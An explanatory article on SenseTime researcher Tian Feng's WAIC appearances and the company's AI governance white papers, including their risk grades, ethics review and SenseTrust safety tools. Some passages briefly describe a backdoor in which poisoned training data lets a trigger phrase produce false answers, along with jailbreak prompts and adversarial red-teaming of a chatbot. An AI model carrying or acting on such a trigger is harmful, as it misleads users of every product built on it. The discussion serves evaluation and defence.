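# Tian Feng's talks at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

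## Who is Tian Feng, and what is known of his appearances at the Shanghai conference?

Tian Feng (田丰) is a Chinese author and industry researcher. He was founding dean of the institute through which SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, publishes on industry and AI governance. He spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in 2021 and 2022, and SenseTime billed him as the moderator of a panel there in 2023. Little information about these appearances is available, and nearly all of it comes from SenseTime.

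WAIC is a yearly conference and trade fair that began in 2018. The Chinese state is heavily involved: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai city government co-hosted the 2021 edition, where more than 1,000 people spoke, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2021). By 2025 the conference was drawing over 1,200 leading experts and more than a hundred product debuts, according to *从上海到世界* ("From Shanghai to the world"), a China Securities Journal report (黄 and 乔, 2025). Someone who "spoke at WAIC" may have appeared at the opening ceremony, a plenary session, the Hong Kong branch, a company's own forum, or a webinar held weeks before the main days.

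SenseTime started in Hong Kong in 2014 and has traded on the city's stock exchange since the end of 2021. SenseTime (2022) said in a release about its forum at that year's WAIC that it had produced more than 49,000 commercial AI models. A year later it was promoting SenseNova, a family of large models. Developers train a large model, also called a foundation model, on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. Researchers in Shanghai, in *通用模型的伦理与治理* (2022) ("Ethics and governance of general-purpose models"), contrast this with the older, labour-intensive practice of building a separate model for each task, which they compare to the work of a small workshop.

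AI governance covers the rules, reviews, tests and institutions intended to keep AI systems safe, lawful and ethical. In January 2020, SenseTime set up a committee of senior managers and outside experts that is formally responsible for ethics at the company. SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance* says the committee sets policy and oversees reviews of the algorithms, data and social impact of the company's product lines. Its chairman in 2023 was Zhang Wang, the general counsel, not Tian.

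Tian's own unit was the Intelligent Industry Research Institute (商汤智能产业研究院), which some of the company's English releases call the "Intelligence Industry Research Institute". It appears to work as an in-house think tank. Gong Chao, its head of technology policy and ethics research in 2022, also took part in a WAIC panel. SenseTime's public list of governance reports includes white papers on balanced development and the ethics of large models, and a report on the metaverse. The list does not separate the institute's work from that of the committee or other departments, so a title's inclusion does not by itself show that Tian was involved.

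### Career and present post

Before SenseTime, Tian was founding dean of the research institute of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud-computing business. The fullest account of his career is CUHK's *Mr. Feng TIAN*, an undated speaker's biography. It lists 11 books, including *Cloud Strategy* and *New Infrastructure*, and visiting posts at several business schools. It also lists advisory work for APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, and membership in a research group of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Speakers usually supply their own conference biographies, so this one is best read as self-description. It describes a commentator on the digital economy for whom ethics is one subject among several, and nothing in it indicates technical work on AI safety.

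He has also used the English name Ben Tian, so a search for him in English needs to cover both names. *SenseTime Practice*, a set of slides on a United Nations website, gives his name as Ben Tian and his title as dean, with a SenseTime e-mail address in the name of Tian Feng.

According to his biography, Tian is, or was, co-director of a centre for computational law and AI ethics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and he held a visiting post at the university's Qingyuan Research Institute. Both bodies are partners of his employer, SenseTime. The Qingyuan institute and SenseTime jointly published a code of AI ethics in 2020. At WAIC 2022, the law and ethics centre joined SenseTime and four other organisations in launching the Technology for Sustainable Development Goals Alliance for Asia, which presented a report on "balanced development" in Asia the same day. SenseTime did not mention Tian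 in its account of the launch. Still, because he is affiliated with both the university and the company, the university's name on a joint publication should not count as an outside endorsement of SenseTime's position.

His present post is uncertain. SenseTime still called him head of the institute in its 2023 WAIC programme. An article on Tencent's news site, *田丰:马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*, names a Tian Feng (田丰) as dean of 快思慢想研究院, literally the "Fast and Slow Thinking Research Institute". Its web address dates it to January 2026. In the article, he answers questions from an unnamed Fortune Global 500 company and discusses AI agents, chips and energy supply over the next five years. It ends with an advertisement for his book on AI in business.

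This is plausibly the same man, but the identification is unconfirmed. The name, the title of dean and the field all match, and the Hong Kong biography describes SenseTime's Tian as an observer for Tencent News. However, the name is not rare, and the article does not mention SenseTime, Alibaba or the Shanghai centre. The inference that he has left SenseTime is also plausible but unconfirmed.

### Appearances at WAIC, 2020 to 2026

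SenseTime has held its own forum at WAIC every year since 2018, and its programmes are the easiest place to look for Tian. Of the programmes from 2021 to 2025, only the 2023 one lists him, as a moderator (SenseTime, 2023). He is not on the programmes for 9 July 2021 (SenseTime, 2021), 2022 (SenseTime, 2022), 2024 (SenseTime, 2024) or 2025 (SenseTime, 2025). The only Tian on the 2025 programme is Tian Ran of the software company Kingsoft Office.

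These absences are weak evidence that he gave no WAIC talks in those years. In 2021 and 2022 he was missing from the company's forum, but two company releases show that he spoke elsewhere under the WAIC name. SenseTime (2021) quoted him from a webinar held more than two weeks before the forum, and SenseTime (2022) reported a speech on AI governance. His absence from the 2024 and 2025 programmes therefore rules out only a talk at the forum's morning session in each of those years.

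| Year | Forum | Role | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No appearance found | – | – | – |
| 2021 | WAIC international webinar "Co-Shaping our Sustainable Future with AI", 22 June | Speaker | SenseTime and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | SenseTime, release of 28 June 2021 |
| 2022 | WAIC session that SenseTime did not name | Invited speaker | White paper "AI Governance for Balanced Development" | SenseTime, release of 5 September 2022 |
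| 2023 | SenseTime AI Forum, "AI+: Regeneration" | Moderator, as announced | Panel "Collaborative Intelligence in the Age of Generative AI" | SenseTime, forum programme |
| 2024 | No appearance found | Not on SenseTime's forum programme | – | SenseTime, forum programme |
| 2025 | No appearance found | Not on SenseTime's forum programme | – | SenseTime, forum programme |
| 2026 | No appearance found | – | – | – |

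No text or reliable report of a WAIC talk by Tian in 2020 has been found. SenseTime and the Qingyuan institute published a code of ethics that year, but SenseTime says it was released at an "AI Sustainable Development Forum for 2030" and does not connect that forum with WAIC. SenseTime records that Tian released a later report, on AI ethics for balanced development, at SFF x SWITCH, an event in Singapore, rather than at WAIC.

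The only quotation from Tian for 2021 comes from SenseTime's account of the webinar. He said that the company adhered to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and had actively advocated a campaign to apply AI to them. He added that its mission was to develop AI that would "advance the world's economies, society and humanity", which gave it a motive to "use AI for good". The quotation contains no examples, no claim that anyone could dispute, and nothing about large models or industry trends.

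The wording is hardly his own either. The phrase about economies, society and humanity also appears in the company slogan on SenseTime's 2021 forum page. Tian's phrases "benefiting people" and "empowering industries" are two of the four headings that group the 12 principles in the 2020 code, and "open innovation", which ends the quotation, is one of the company's declared core values. Tian may well have believed all of it, but he was delivering his employer's message as its representative, so the quotation is not good evidence of a personal philosophy.

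SenseTime's ethics page also mentions that the company presented its thinking on AI governance at WAIC 2021, under a heading that described its answer as "development". The page lists no speaker. This could be the webinar or a different session with another speaker, so it does not belong in Tian's record without further proof.

The 2022 speech is better documented, but SenseTime gave neither the day nor the name of the session. The company's release about the speech is dated 5 September. The conference opened on 1 September and lasted three days, according to SenseTime's (2022) opening-day release, so the speech probably came a few days before the announcement. The opening-day release also lists company staff at several events that year. The chief operating officer addressed a summit on talent, a vice president spoke at a conference on spatio-temporal AI, and the general manager for Hong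 Kong appeared at the Hong Kong branch.

In 2023 Tian had a twenty-minute slot with four panellists and signed the opening letter of a white paper on large models. That is the only year his WAIC record includes anything about large models.

No text or reliable report of a WAIC talk by him has been found for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The 2026 conference included a forum on global AI governance and sustainable development, which would suit his interests. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a report written for that forum on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence, does not include him in its list of contributors and advisers. Like the company programmes, this list does not show whether he spoke elsewhere at the conference.

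### Press coverage and the weight of the evidence

The clearest press trace of Tian at WAIC is on the website of the Australian news agency AAP, which posted SenseTime's release about his speech in September 2022. The page names the company as the source (SenseTime, 2022) and includes a notice that AAP had no part in creating the text. It even reproduces a misprint from the release, which said Tian would share "key massages" from the white paper. Because no reporter worked on the text, the AAP page has the same value as evidence as SenseTime's own.

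SenseTime therefore chose the remarks. From the 2022 speech it picked Tian's statement that AI governance had reached a "Stage of Implementation", and it added a quotation in which he names the company's three ethical principles and its next goal. No Chinese newspaper or news site is known to have quoted him directly from a WAIC session in any year. The Chinese press may still have covered him, because WAIC receives heavy coverage in China and a remark by a company's research dean could easily appear in the middle of a long round-up, under his name or only his title. It is not yet possible to say which of his points journalists found worth repeating.

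SenseTime's 2023 agenda names Tian as a panel moderator, but it was marked as subject to change. Even if the panel went ahead as announced, a moderator's job is to question other people, and the panel's title reflects the organisers' interests rather than Tian's views. SenseTime's 2024 page describes the exhibition in the past tense, which suggests that someone revised it after the event. His absence from the 2024 forum is therefore more certain than his presence at the 2023 one.

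A company release is good evidence that a speech took place and of its general subject, since a firm has little reason to invent a talk at a public conference. For the 2021 webinar, SenseTime also published an image labelled with Tian's name and the event. A release is much weaker evidence of exact words, because press offices commonly draft or polish quotations, which the speaker approves on the employer's behalf. Tian's 2022 quotation gives three principles, that AI should be sustainable, human-centric and controllable. SenseTime (2021) had reported the same three from its chief executive, Xu Li, at the previous year's conference. Tian was passing on a settled company position, and we cannot tell from the release whether he helped to write it. An English release may also be a translation, so a fine distinction in its wording may not reflect anything he said.

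Unlike these sources, a newspaper quotation would come through a reporter with no stake in the message. It would still be only a fragment, and the reporter may have taken it from a handout. It would count as evidence of a WAIC talk only if the article named the session or at least the day, because Chinese media also ask industry commentators for remarks unrelated to the conference.

Of the four, a signed text comes closest to a person's considered view. Tian signed the opening letter of the 2023 white paper and so accepted responsibility for its argument, whoever drafted it. His signature on the letter does not show that he wrote every chapter that follows, or that he said any of it aloud in Shanghai.

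## What did Tian argue in 2022 about putting AI governance into practice?

In September 2022, Tian argued that AI already had plenty of ethical principles and that companies should now show by technical means whether they follow them. In SenseTime's account of the speech, which gives little more detail, he said that companies and their stakeholders should promote transparency through technical verification, and he named "responsible and verifiable AI" as SenseTime's next goal.

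The reasoning is in the white paper he was presenting, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* ("AI Governance for Balanced Development"), by Hu Zhengkun and Tian (2022). Hu, the first-listed author, was SenseTime's director of research on AI ethics and governance. The company's ethics committee published the paper as an annual report, and eight SenseTime executives and two professors sat on its editorial board. The paper does not show which passages Tian wrote.

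### Three stages and three gaps

Hu and Tian divide the recent history of AI governance into three stages. Stage 1.0, a discussion of principles, began in September 2016, when Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft published the principles of their Partnership on AI. Stage 2.0, a discussion of policy, began with the European Commission's white paper of February 2020, which proposed to regulate AI according to risk. By 2022 the OECD had counted more than 700 policy initiatives in over 60 countries.

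Stage 3.0, technical verification, starts in 2022. In May, Singapore released AI.Verify, an open-source toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles. In June, Spain and the European Commission presented a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Meanwhile, RAII, an American institute, was offering to certify organisations for responsible AI.

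In the paper, "technical verification" means both testing in practice whether principles, policies and standards are workable and using technical tools to check whether a particular organisation complies with them. A company can do much of the first alone, but checking compliance is harder when the company is examining itself.

Hu and Tian then describe three relationships that governance has to get right. On the gap between ideals and action, they cite an IBM study in which more than half of the organisations surveyed had published or endorsed ethical principles, but fewer than a quarter had put them into practice. They blame the lack of agreed standards and the overlap with data governance and information security teams, which already do some of the same work. They also admit, in a company report, that business units lose interest when ethics work brings no short-term return.

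Tian and his co-authors argued that AI governance is hard to put into practice because lawmakers and engineers read the same requirement differently, so someone has to turn it into a standard that a product team can carry out. They wanted practitioners to help draft policy, and standards that work across agencies and borders. They also asked for a fairly permissive environment for the industry, as one would expect from an AI company like SenseTime.

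Hu and Tian's account of the gap between technology and users is less convincing. Only 40% of consumers in the IBM study trusted companies to develop and deploy new technology responsibly and ethically, which Hu and Tian treat as a sign that users understand AI governance poorly. But they also cite the same IBM document for the finding that fewer than a quarter of organisations act on their principles. If that is right, consumers who distrust companies understand the situation rather well. Hu and Tian also write that users may mistake a newly installed system's poor recognition rate for algorithmic discrimination. That can happen, but a fault that engineers will fix next month is still discriminatory if it mainly affects one group of people in the meantime. This question is central for a company that sells face recognition.

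### The four levels

To say how far governance has succeeded, the white paper uses a ladder of four levels. The English names are SenseTime's:

- Functional (可用): the system's functions and performance meet the needs of the intended use.
- Reliable (可靠): it is secure and robust enough for the place where it will run, and for continued operation there.
- Controllable (可控): it protects people's autonomy and rights, and people keep control of it.
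- Trustworthy (可信): its design and its use accord with human values and ethics.

Engineers know how to test the two lower levels. They can also test part of the third, for instance by checking that a stop button works. Hu and Tian propose no test for the top level, and they do not say whose values count when values conflict.

The Chinese phrase translated as "responsible and verifiable AI", 负责任且可评估, is closer to "responsible and assessable", which is a more modest goal. The paper breaks it down into seven requirements. A system should be responsible towards people, society and the environment. Someone should be answerable for each component, and an ethical risk assessment should come before launch. Logs should cover the system's whole life, and there should be objective evidence that governance had an effect. The last requirement is the most demanding, and it is fair to apply it to the paper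 itself.

### Where "balanced development" came from

The title phrase, "balanced development" (平衡发展), is older than the white paper, and its meaning has shifted. The code of ethics that SenseTime launched at its own forum, *AI 可持续发展白皮书* by Tian, Liu, Lü and colleagues (2020), dates from June 2020. On his slides for the United Nations, Tian labelled its four groups of principles in English as AI ethics, AI inclusive, AI industrialization and AI trustable. The code uses "balanced development" only once, to mean even growth between regions and between town and country, not the governance of AI.

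They became a doctrine in the next report, *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* ("AI ethics for balanced development"), which Tian released in Singapore on 11 November 2021, according to SenseTime (2021). Tian, Liu, Lü and colleagues (2021) collected AI ethics policies from around the world and sorted them into three groups, which became the company's three principles: sustainable development, human-centredness and controllable technology. Much of the balance they seek is between civilisations. They take a list of civilisations from the political scientist Samuel Huntington and argue that all of them can accept shared development as a value.

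The 2021 report also argues that society should use helpful AI now, watch it widely and correct it as it goes, just as people took aspirin for decades before anyone explained in 1971 how it works. The report adds that it is very easy to judge whether the results of an AI application are good or bad. The aspirin example shows that a useful technology need not wait for a full theory, but it doesn't show that harm is easy to see. Drug regulators now require controlled trials before a drug is sold because doctors and patients can miss side effects, and a biased lending model may be just as hard to spot from outside.

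By 2022 the phrase had become a claim about timing. Hu and Tian compare development and governance to a car's engine and steering wheel, and they quote SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, who warns that early rules may hold AI back, while late ones may follow a catastrophe and cost more. Few people would reject this, but it does little to settle disputes about particular rules because it gives no way to tell when to intervene.

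The meaning of "controllable technology" changed as well. In 2021 it also meant Chinese self-reliance in core technology, and the report describes work to adapt SenseTime's software to chips from the Chinese makers Cambricon and Hygon. Under the 2022 definition, which no longer includes the chips, humans develop AI and bear the ethical responsibility for what it does, and AI serves them and stays under their control.

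### How SenseTime reviews a product

The white paper gives the most detail on company procedure. The ethics committee has four internal and two external members, with a secretariat, an expert advisory group and a working group beneath it. Separate mechanisms deal with risks from data and from algorithms. Reviewers assign the risks of using a product one of five grades, based on the product's effect on its own final safety, personal rights, market fairness, public safety and ecological safety.

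| Grade | Products in the grade |
|---|---|
| E0, no ethical risk | No machine learning and no AI functions |
| E1, low risk | No obvious effect on the five areas |
| E2, medium risk | An indirect or potentially important effect |
| E3, high risk | A direct bearing on the five areas |
| E4, prohibited | Contrary to SenseTime's principles or to the law |

A product team can first do a self-assessment. It must then submit the product for ethical review on an internal platform when the project starts, before release, and once the product is in operation. Reviewers can reject a proposal, halt a project under development, or withdraw a product already on sale.

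Using these powers matters more than having them. The only figures on their use come from Tian and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that the company had reviewed all new product proposals since the system began and rejected 10% of them. If accurate, that is a meaningful share. But they did not say how many proposals there were, name a rejected product or say whether any were revised and resubmitted.

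Hu and Tian give one example, a robot that plays Chinese chess with children. SenseTime launched it on 9 August 2022 as its first AI product for the home. It uses a camera to track the board and a mechanical arm, accurate to within millimetres, to move real pieces. Hu and Tian describe its 26 levels of difficulty and its astronaut costume, and say it improves children's concentration and avoids straining their eyes. They do not report its risk grade or any test results, so the discussion below only illustrates how their scheme might apply.

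E0 doesn't apply because the robot uses machine learning, and nothing suggests that it belongs in E4. E1 seems too low for a moving arm within reach of a child's fingers. The wording of the grades points to E3, because the arm directly affects product safety and a camera in a family home affects personal rights. A reviewer might choose E2 if the arm were too weak to hurt anyone and the images never left the device. The paper gives no rule for choosing between E2 and E3, and "direct" and "indirect" are open to interpretation.

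A functional robot recognises the pieces and makes legal moves. A reliable one still does so in bad light, after a year of use, or when a child's hand gets in the way. A controllable one should stop safely on a fault and let a parent take over at any moment. Whether it is trustworthy would depend on what happens to the pictures of the child and whether the promises about concentration and eyesight are true. The paper gives no evidence for those promises, so by its own requirement of objective evidence, the showcase reads as an advertisement.

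### Can a company verify itself?

The company is best placed to do part of the inspection, because it has the code and the training data and can stop a product before anyone outside knows it exists. Hu and Tian describe a platform that attacks SenseTime's own models, for example with inputs designed to fool them, and scores how well they resist. Outsiders without access to the models could do only some of this testing.

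But they publish no scores. In the 2021 report, Tian and colleagues likewise list 87 schemes for measuring accuracy and 1,279 test datasets, but not the results. According to the white paper, testing nevertheless ensures the "trustworthiness and controllability" of all the company's commercial algorithms. Accuracy tests cannot establish that an algorithm is trustworthy as the paper defines it.

The committee is only partly independent. Under the 2021 rules, outsiders must hold at least a third of the seats, have no other post at the company, and be free of ties that could impair their judgement. They hold two of the six seats, which is the minimum and leaves executives with a clear majority. According to SenseTime's current ethics page, the board of directors or at least two internal members nominate the outsiders. These arrangements may produce good advice, but they do not amount to outside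 verification. The company's international certificates cover a narrower field, information security and privacy management.

The US sanctions are the hardest test of the scheme. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added SenseTime to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The department linked those companies to repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. On 10 December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. It said a SenseTime subsidiary had developed face recognition that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, and cited the subsidiary's patent applications. SenseTime replied that the accusations were unfounded and reflected a basic misperception of the company, and that it had been caught up in geopolitical tension.

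Neither the Treasury's designation, which is not a court judgment, nor SenseTime's denial settles the dispute. SenseTime's definition of human-centredness includes the unbiased use of technology, so a product like the one the Treasury described would seem to belong in E4. Verification ought to help resolve such disputes, and a published review could have shown whether the product existed, what grade it received and what the company did about it. Hu and Tian, writing nine months after the Treasury's decision, do not mention the sanctions.

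### Lawmaking after 2022

Policymaking sped up after 2022, though it should have tapered off if the three stages really followed one another. China's interim rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Trial measures on ethics review from the same year require organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas to set up review committees, so having a body like SenseTime's was no longer purely a company's choice. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Zhang Xin, in an undated article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes a move from voluntary norms to a mixture of voluntary and binding ones.

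The stages are more useful as a record of when each activity became widespread. Even in 2022 they overlapped. For example, a regulatory sandbox, one of the paper's markers for Stage 3.0, is partly a tool for making policy.

Tian's emphasis on verification has held up better than the chronology. In the Fudan University report *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), Yao, Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2026) find that the debate has moved from ethical principles to how to measure AI, how to supervise it and who is responsible. They point to capability evaluations, audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also describe governments pulling back from regulation. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Britain postponed legislation, and the EU began to lighten the procedures in its AI Act.

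In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. This supports one of the complaints in the white paper, where Hu and Tian had named the lack of agreed standards as an obstacle three years earlier. But it also implies that law and verification depend on each other and have to develop together, and presenting them as a sequence of stages obscures this.

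The Act lets providers do their own conformity checks for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Biometric systems, which include much of SenseTime's traditional business, need a check by an outside body unless the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. In either case, the provider is accountable to a public authority that can demand documents and impose fines, and SenseTime's 2022 scheme has no equivalent authority.

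### What survived by 2025

SenseTime still uses much of the scheme. Its ethics brochure of December 2025, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理*, repeats the four levels in almost the same words. It also keeps balanced development and its three principles, the grades E0 to E4, the three review points, and the goal of responsible and assessable AI. The brochure has no named author, so it is evidence of company policy rather than of Tian's later views.

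SenseTime has added detail to some of its procedure. Low-risk products now get self-checks, medium-risk ones spot checks and high-risk ones a full review. A team whose product is rated E4 must redesign or abandon it. New safety rules for large models also limit data use and content. A timeline of SenseTime's own progress has replaced the three stages of world governance.

The list of design principles also changed. The 2022 list had eight entries, including "verifiable" (可验证), which meant that others should be able to reproduce a model's results under the same or similar conditions. The 2025 list has seven entries. It adds data quality and intellectual property, and no longer has a separate entry for verifiability.

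There has been some progress on outside checks. In January 2025, SenseTime's ethics committee obtained certification in a pilot launched by China's science ministry and market regulator. The certificate covers the committee's management system, so the public can learn little from it about any one product. SenseTime also concedes in the brochure that existing ethical evaluations do not fully cover the new risks of large models, and it lists publishing reports on its ethics reviews among its aims for 2026 and 2027.

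## What did Tian and his institute say about large models in 2023?

In 2023 Tian wrote that large models need values that everyone can share. With a co-author, he also called for rules aimed at harms these models already cause. Both arguments come from a white paper SenseTime released at that year's WAIC. There is no known record of what he said aloud there.

### The panel

SenseTime's forum closed with the panel "Collaborative Intelligence in the Age of Generative AI", straight after a ten-minute talk on ethics by Zhang Wang. In its programme, SenseTime (2023) listed Tian as moderator and four panellists:

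- Ji Weidong, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University
- Zhu Xufeng, dean of the public policy school at Tsinghua University
- James Ong, founder of the Artificial Intelligence International Institute
- Zheng Yongqiang, deputy general manager of Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance in China

A July 2023 photograph in SenseTime's 2025 ethics brochure shows that the panel took place. The caption names the same four people and gives the subject as AI ethics, but it does not name Tian. It therefore does not confirm that he moderated, but the company may have listed only its guests, so the caption is not evidence that someone else did.

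Ji heads the university centre for computational law and AI ethics that co-produced the white paper, and he sat on the paper's editorial board.

### Three-way alignment

Hu Zhengkun and Tian wrote the white paper, *日日新，思无邪* (2023), as well as the previous year's. The title joins two phrases from the Confucian classics, roughly "new every day" and "no wayward thoughts". The first is also SenseNova's Chinese name. Tian's institute and Ji's centre produced the paper as the 2023 annual report of SenseTime's ethics committee. The opening letter, addressed to people who work on large models, is the only part signed by Tian alone.

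In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting a system to do what people intend. Tian uses the word for three relationships, and only the first fits that meaning.

**AI with people.** Tian wants an AI system's goals to match its user's intentions, and its ethics to match human values, social customs, law and policy. He says developers should look for bias in training data and in the settings where they plan to use a model. They should also draw up risk checklists and use feedback to correct faults, add new risks and refine their principles. He expects this work to continue as AI advances, because human values also took shape gradually.

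The feedback is to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay on large models in a Hong Kong journal, lists RLHF as one of the differences between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3.

RLHF teaches a model what its raters prefer, which is not necessarily what humanity values. Tian also doesn't rank the things he wants a model to follow. If a user asks for a convincing phone fraud script, the user's intention conflicts with the law, and that case is easy to resolve. It is much harder when a custom conflicts with the law, or a law conflicts with human rights.

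To show why the matter is urgent, Tian cites the McKinsey Global Institute for the claim that AI is helping to transform society ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, at 300 times the scale and with almost 3,000 times the impact. The last number is the first two multiplied together. The figures appear to go back to a 2015 article by three McKinsey directors, who estimated the combined effect of four trends: the growth of cities in emerging economies, faster technological change, ageing populations, and closer global links in trade and finance. If so, the estimate is not about AI and cannot support a claim about how fast AI is changing society.

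On relations between people, Tian again uses Samuel Huntington's list of civilisations, each with its own values, and adds differences in wealth and stage of development. These differences are old, he writes, but AI services now cross continents and have hundreds of millions of users. He therefore wants a "unified" system of values built on mutual respect, tolerance and understanding.

One system of values can respect all those differences if the shared part is small. People who disagree about religion or the duties of children to their parents can still agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make poison. Respect and tolerance are also partly rules for living with disagreement, so they do not require everyone to hold the same beliefs. But a chatbot has to answer specific questions, and "be tolerant" will often not determine the answer.

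The difficulty appears in one of the jointly written chapters, which describes how SenseTime tested its chatbot, SenseChat, with politically sensitive prompts. What counts as politically sensitive varies greatly between countries, and Hu and Tian do not say whose standard the testers applied. For a service in China the standard is probably Chinese law, and the country's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A developer in another country would need a different standard.

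Tian hoped the UN's Global Digital Compact would provide the common framework. Governments adopted it in September 2024, about when he expected. The subjects he lists from the compact include internet access, people's choices about their data, human rights online, and accountability for discrimination and misleading content. Agreement on these is useful, but it would not settle how a model should discuss abortion or a disputed border.

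SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* words the company's own principle more cautiously in English, listing "pursuing consensus among different cultures" as part of being human-centric without assuming that the consensus exists. Tian's "universal human values" remain a hope because he doesn't separate universal rules from local ones. A workable version might combine a short list of universal prohibitions with local rules for everything else.

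Tian's third concern is the relationship of people and technology with the environment, because ecological damage could cause social collapse. He cites the Club of Rome's 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* for the view that once the world economy has outgrown the planet's limits, it can only collapse or deliberately shrink its ecological footprint. The term "ecological footprint" dates from the 1990s, so the wording must be later than he thinks, but the argument is a fair summary of the report's concern.

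He asks AI companies and research bodies to take responsibility for the environment and for sustainable energy, but he doesn't say how they should do so or how much electricity SenseNova uses. The seven governance principles in the jointly written chapters do not include the environment, which suggests that this part of the scheme interested Tian more than the committee. In its 2024 report, SenseTime aimed for its emissions to peak by 2025 and reach net zero by 2050, while its total computing power had grown to 23,000 petaflops.

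### From AI 1.0 to AI 2.0

The rest of the white paper is joint work. Hu and Tian divide the industry's history at 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. In "AI 1.0", companies built a separate model for each task, which was slow and expensive. In "AI 2.0", they train one large model and then fine-tune it (train it a little further) for a particular use.

Along with this change, tasks became open-ended, models began to handle several kinds of data at once, and the emphasis moved from classifying things to generating them.

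Hu and Tian date the start of AI 1.0 to 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. They claim that machines became better than the human eye that year, which is about three years too early. The winning program got roughly 15% of the images wrong by the contest's measure, while a trained person got about 5% wrong. The mistake does not affect their main point, which is about how companies build products.

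Under the old method, a fault in a face-recognition model stayed in that model. Suppose instead that a bank's help desk, a hospital's note-taking program and a school's tutor all run on fine-tuned versions of the same large model. If someone has poisoned its training data so that a certain phrase triggers false answers, all three products may inherit the weakness. Fine-tuning on bank documents won't necessarily reveal the phrase or remove its effect. The large model's developer can fix the fault in a new version, but the bank, the hospital and the school must each install it.

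Open-ended use makes testing harder as well. Testers can list the situations a number-plate reader will be used in, but not everything people will ask a chatbot. Hu and Tian also concede that safety measures can make a model perform worse, which gives companies competing on performance a reason to use fewer of them.

The current risks they list include invented facts, leaks of personal data from training sets, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and automated scripts for fraud. They also mention an AI that learned a Disney artist's style from 32 pictures, and protests by Hollywood writers who feared for their jobs.

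### Test results for selected readers

SenseTime tested all the applications in the SenseNova family. People scored SenseChat's answers on qualities such as relevance and readability, and checked them for factual and logical errors. Testers reworded questions or added irrelevant material to see whether the answers stayed consistent. They also tried to get the chatbot to reveal private information.

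Hu and Tian report that SenseNova handled risk rather well compared with the main models of its kind worldwide. They do not name those models or give any scores. They write that, for security reasons, SenseTime would share the results only with selected recipients.

The reason is sound for the prompts themselves, since a list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards would help attackers, and SenseNova was still open only to invited users. But the number of prompts, the overall failure rate and the names of the rival models would have helped an attacker very little. Without those details, readers cannot check the favourable comparison, so it deserves no more weight than any other company's praise of its own product.

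### SenseTrust

The white paper also introduced SenseTrust, which Hu and Tian compared to a fuse that protects electrical equipment from a surge. Its tools cover the data that goes into a model, the model itself, and the content that comes out. SenseTime (2023) gave more performance figures in a release about ten days after the conference.

| Level | Main tools | SenseTime's figures |
|---|---|---|
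| Data | Remove personal details; find and clean poisoned data; check for bias and legal compliance | Over 95% of poisoned data detected |
| Model | Test for security, fairness and explainability; filter out inputs designed to fool a model | Over 30 test dimensions for generative models; up to 98% of hostile inputs detected |
| Application: deepfakes | Detect forged images and video; identify the forgery method | Over 99% accuracy on mainstream test sets; over 90% in tracing more than ten forgery methods |
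| Application: watermarks | Hide a 256-bit mark in text, images, audio or video | Over 99% extraction accuracy after interference such as cropping or compression |

At the data level, SenseTime also offers a "sandbox" in which several organisations can train a model together without showing one another their data. At the model level, it can retrain a weak model on hostile examples, or place a filter it calls an "AI firewall" in front of the model without changing the model itself.

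To improve its deepfake detector, SenseTime runs a platform that produces forgeries using dozens of methods. The detector looks for mismatches in facial expression, movement and sound. This is a sensible design, but a 99% score on a standard test set is weak evidence that it can catch forgeries made by a method the developers have not seen. Hu and Tian partly address this by claiming that the detector beats similar products by more than 20% on newer composite forgeries, such as those made with the image generator Midjourney. They don't name the products or say whether they mean 20 percentage points.

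Even if a detector really is 99% accurate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a bank checks 100,000 faces, of which 100 are fake, and the detector is right 99% of the time on both real and fake ones. It would catch 99 fakes but also raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. The company said that more than ten banks were using its system and that it stopped over 20% more attacks than the industry norm. The company did not publish a false-alarm rate, though false alarms are what a bank's customers would notice.

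The watermark is a message that SenseTime's software hides in content while generating it. Only someone with the right decoder and key can read the message. SenseTime's image generator, SenseMirage, and its digital-human service, SenseAvatar, both use the watermark.

The 99% could mean that 99 in 100 marks are recovered without errors, which would be impressive, or that 99% of the individual bits are correct. In the second case, a 256-bit mark would contain two or three errors on average. If the errors are independent, only about 8% of marks would be error-free, although error-correcting codes could repair many of the others. In either case, a forger can use a generator that adds no watermark, so the lack of a mark does not show that a picture is real.

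### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that described AI laboratories as caught in an out-of-control race. The letter called on them to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By 7 July more than 33,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

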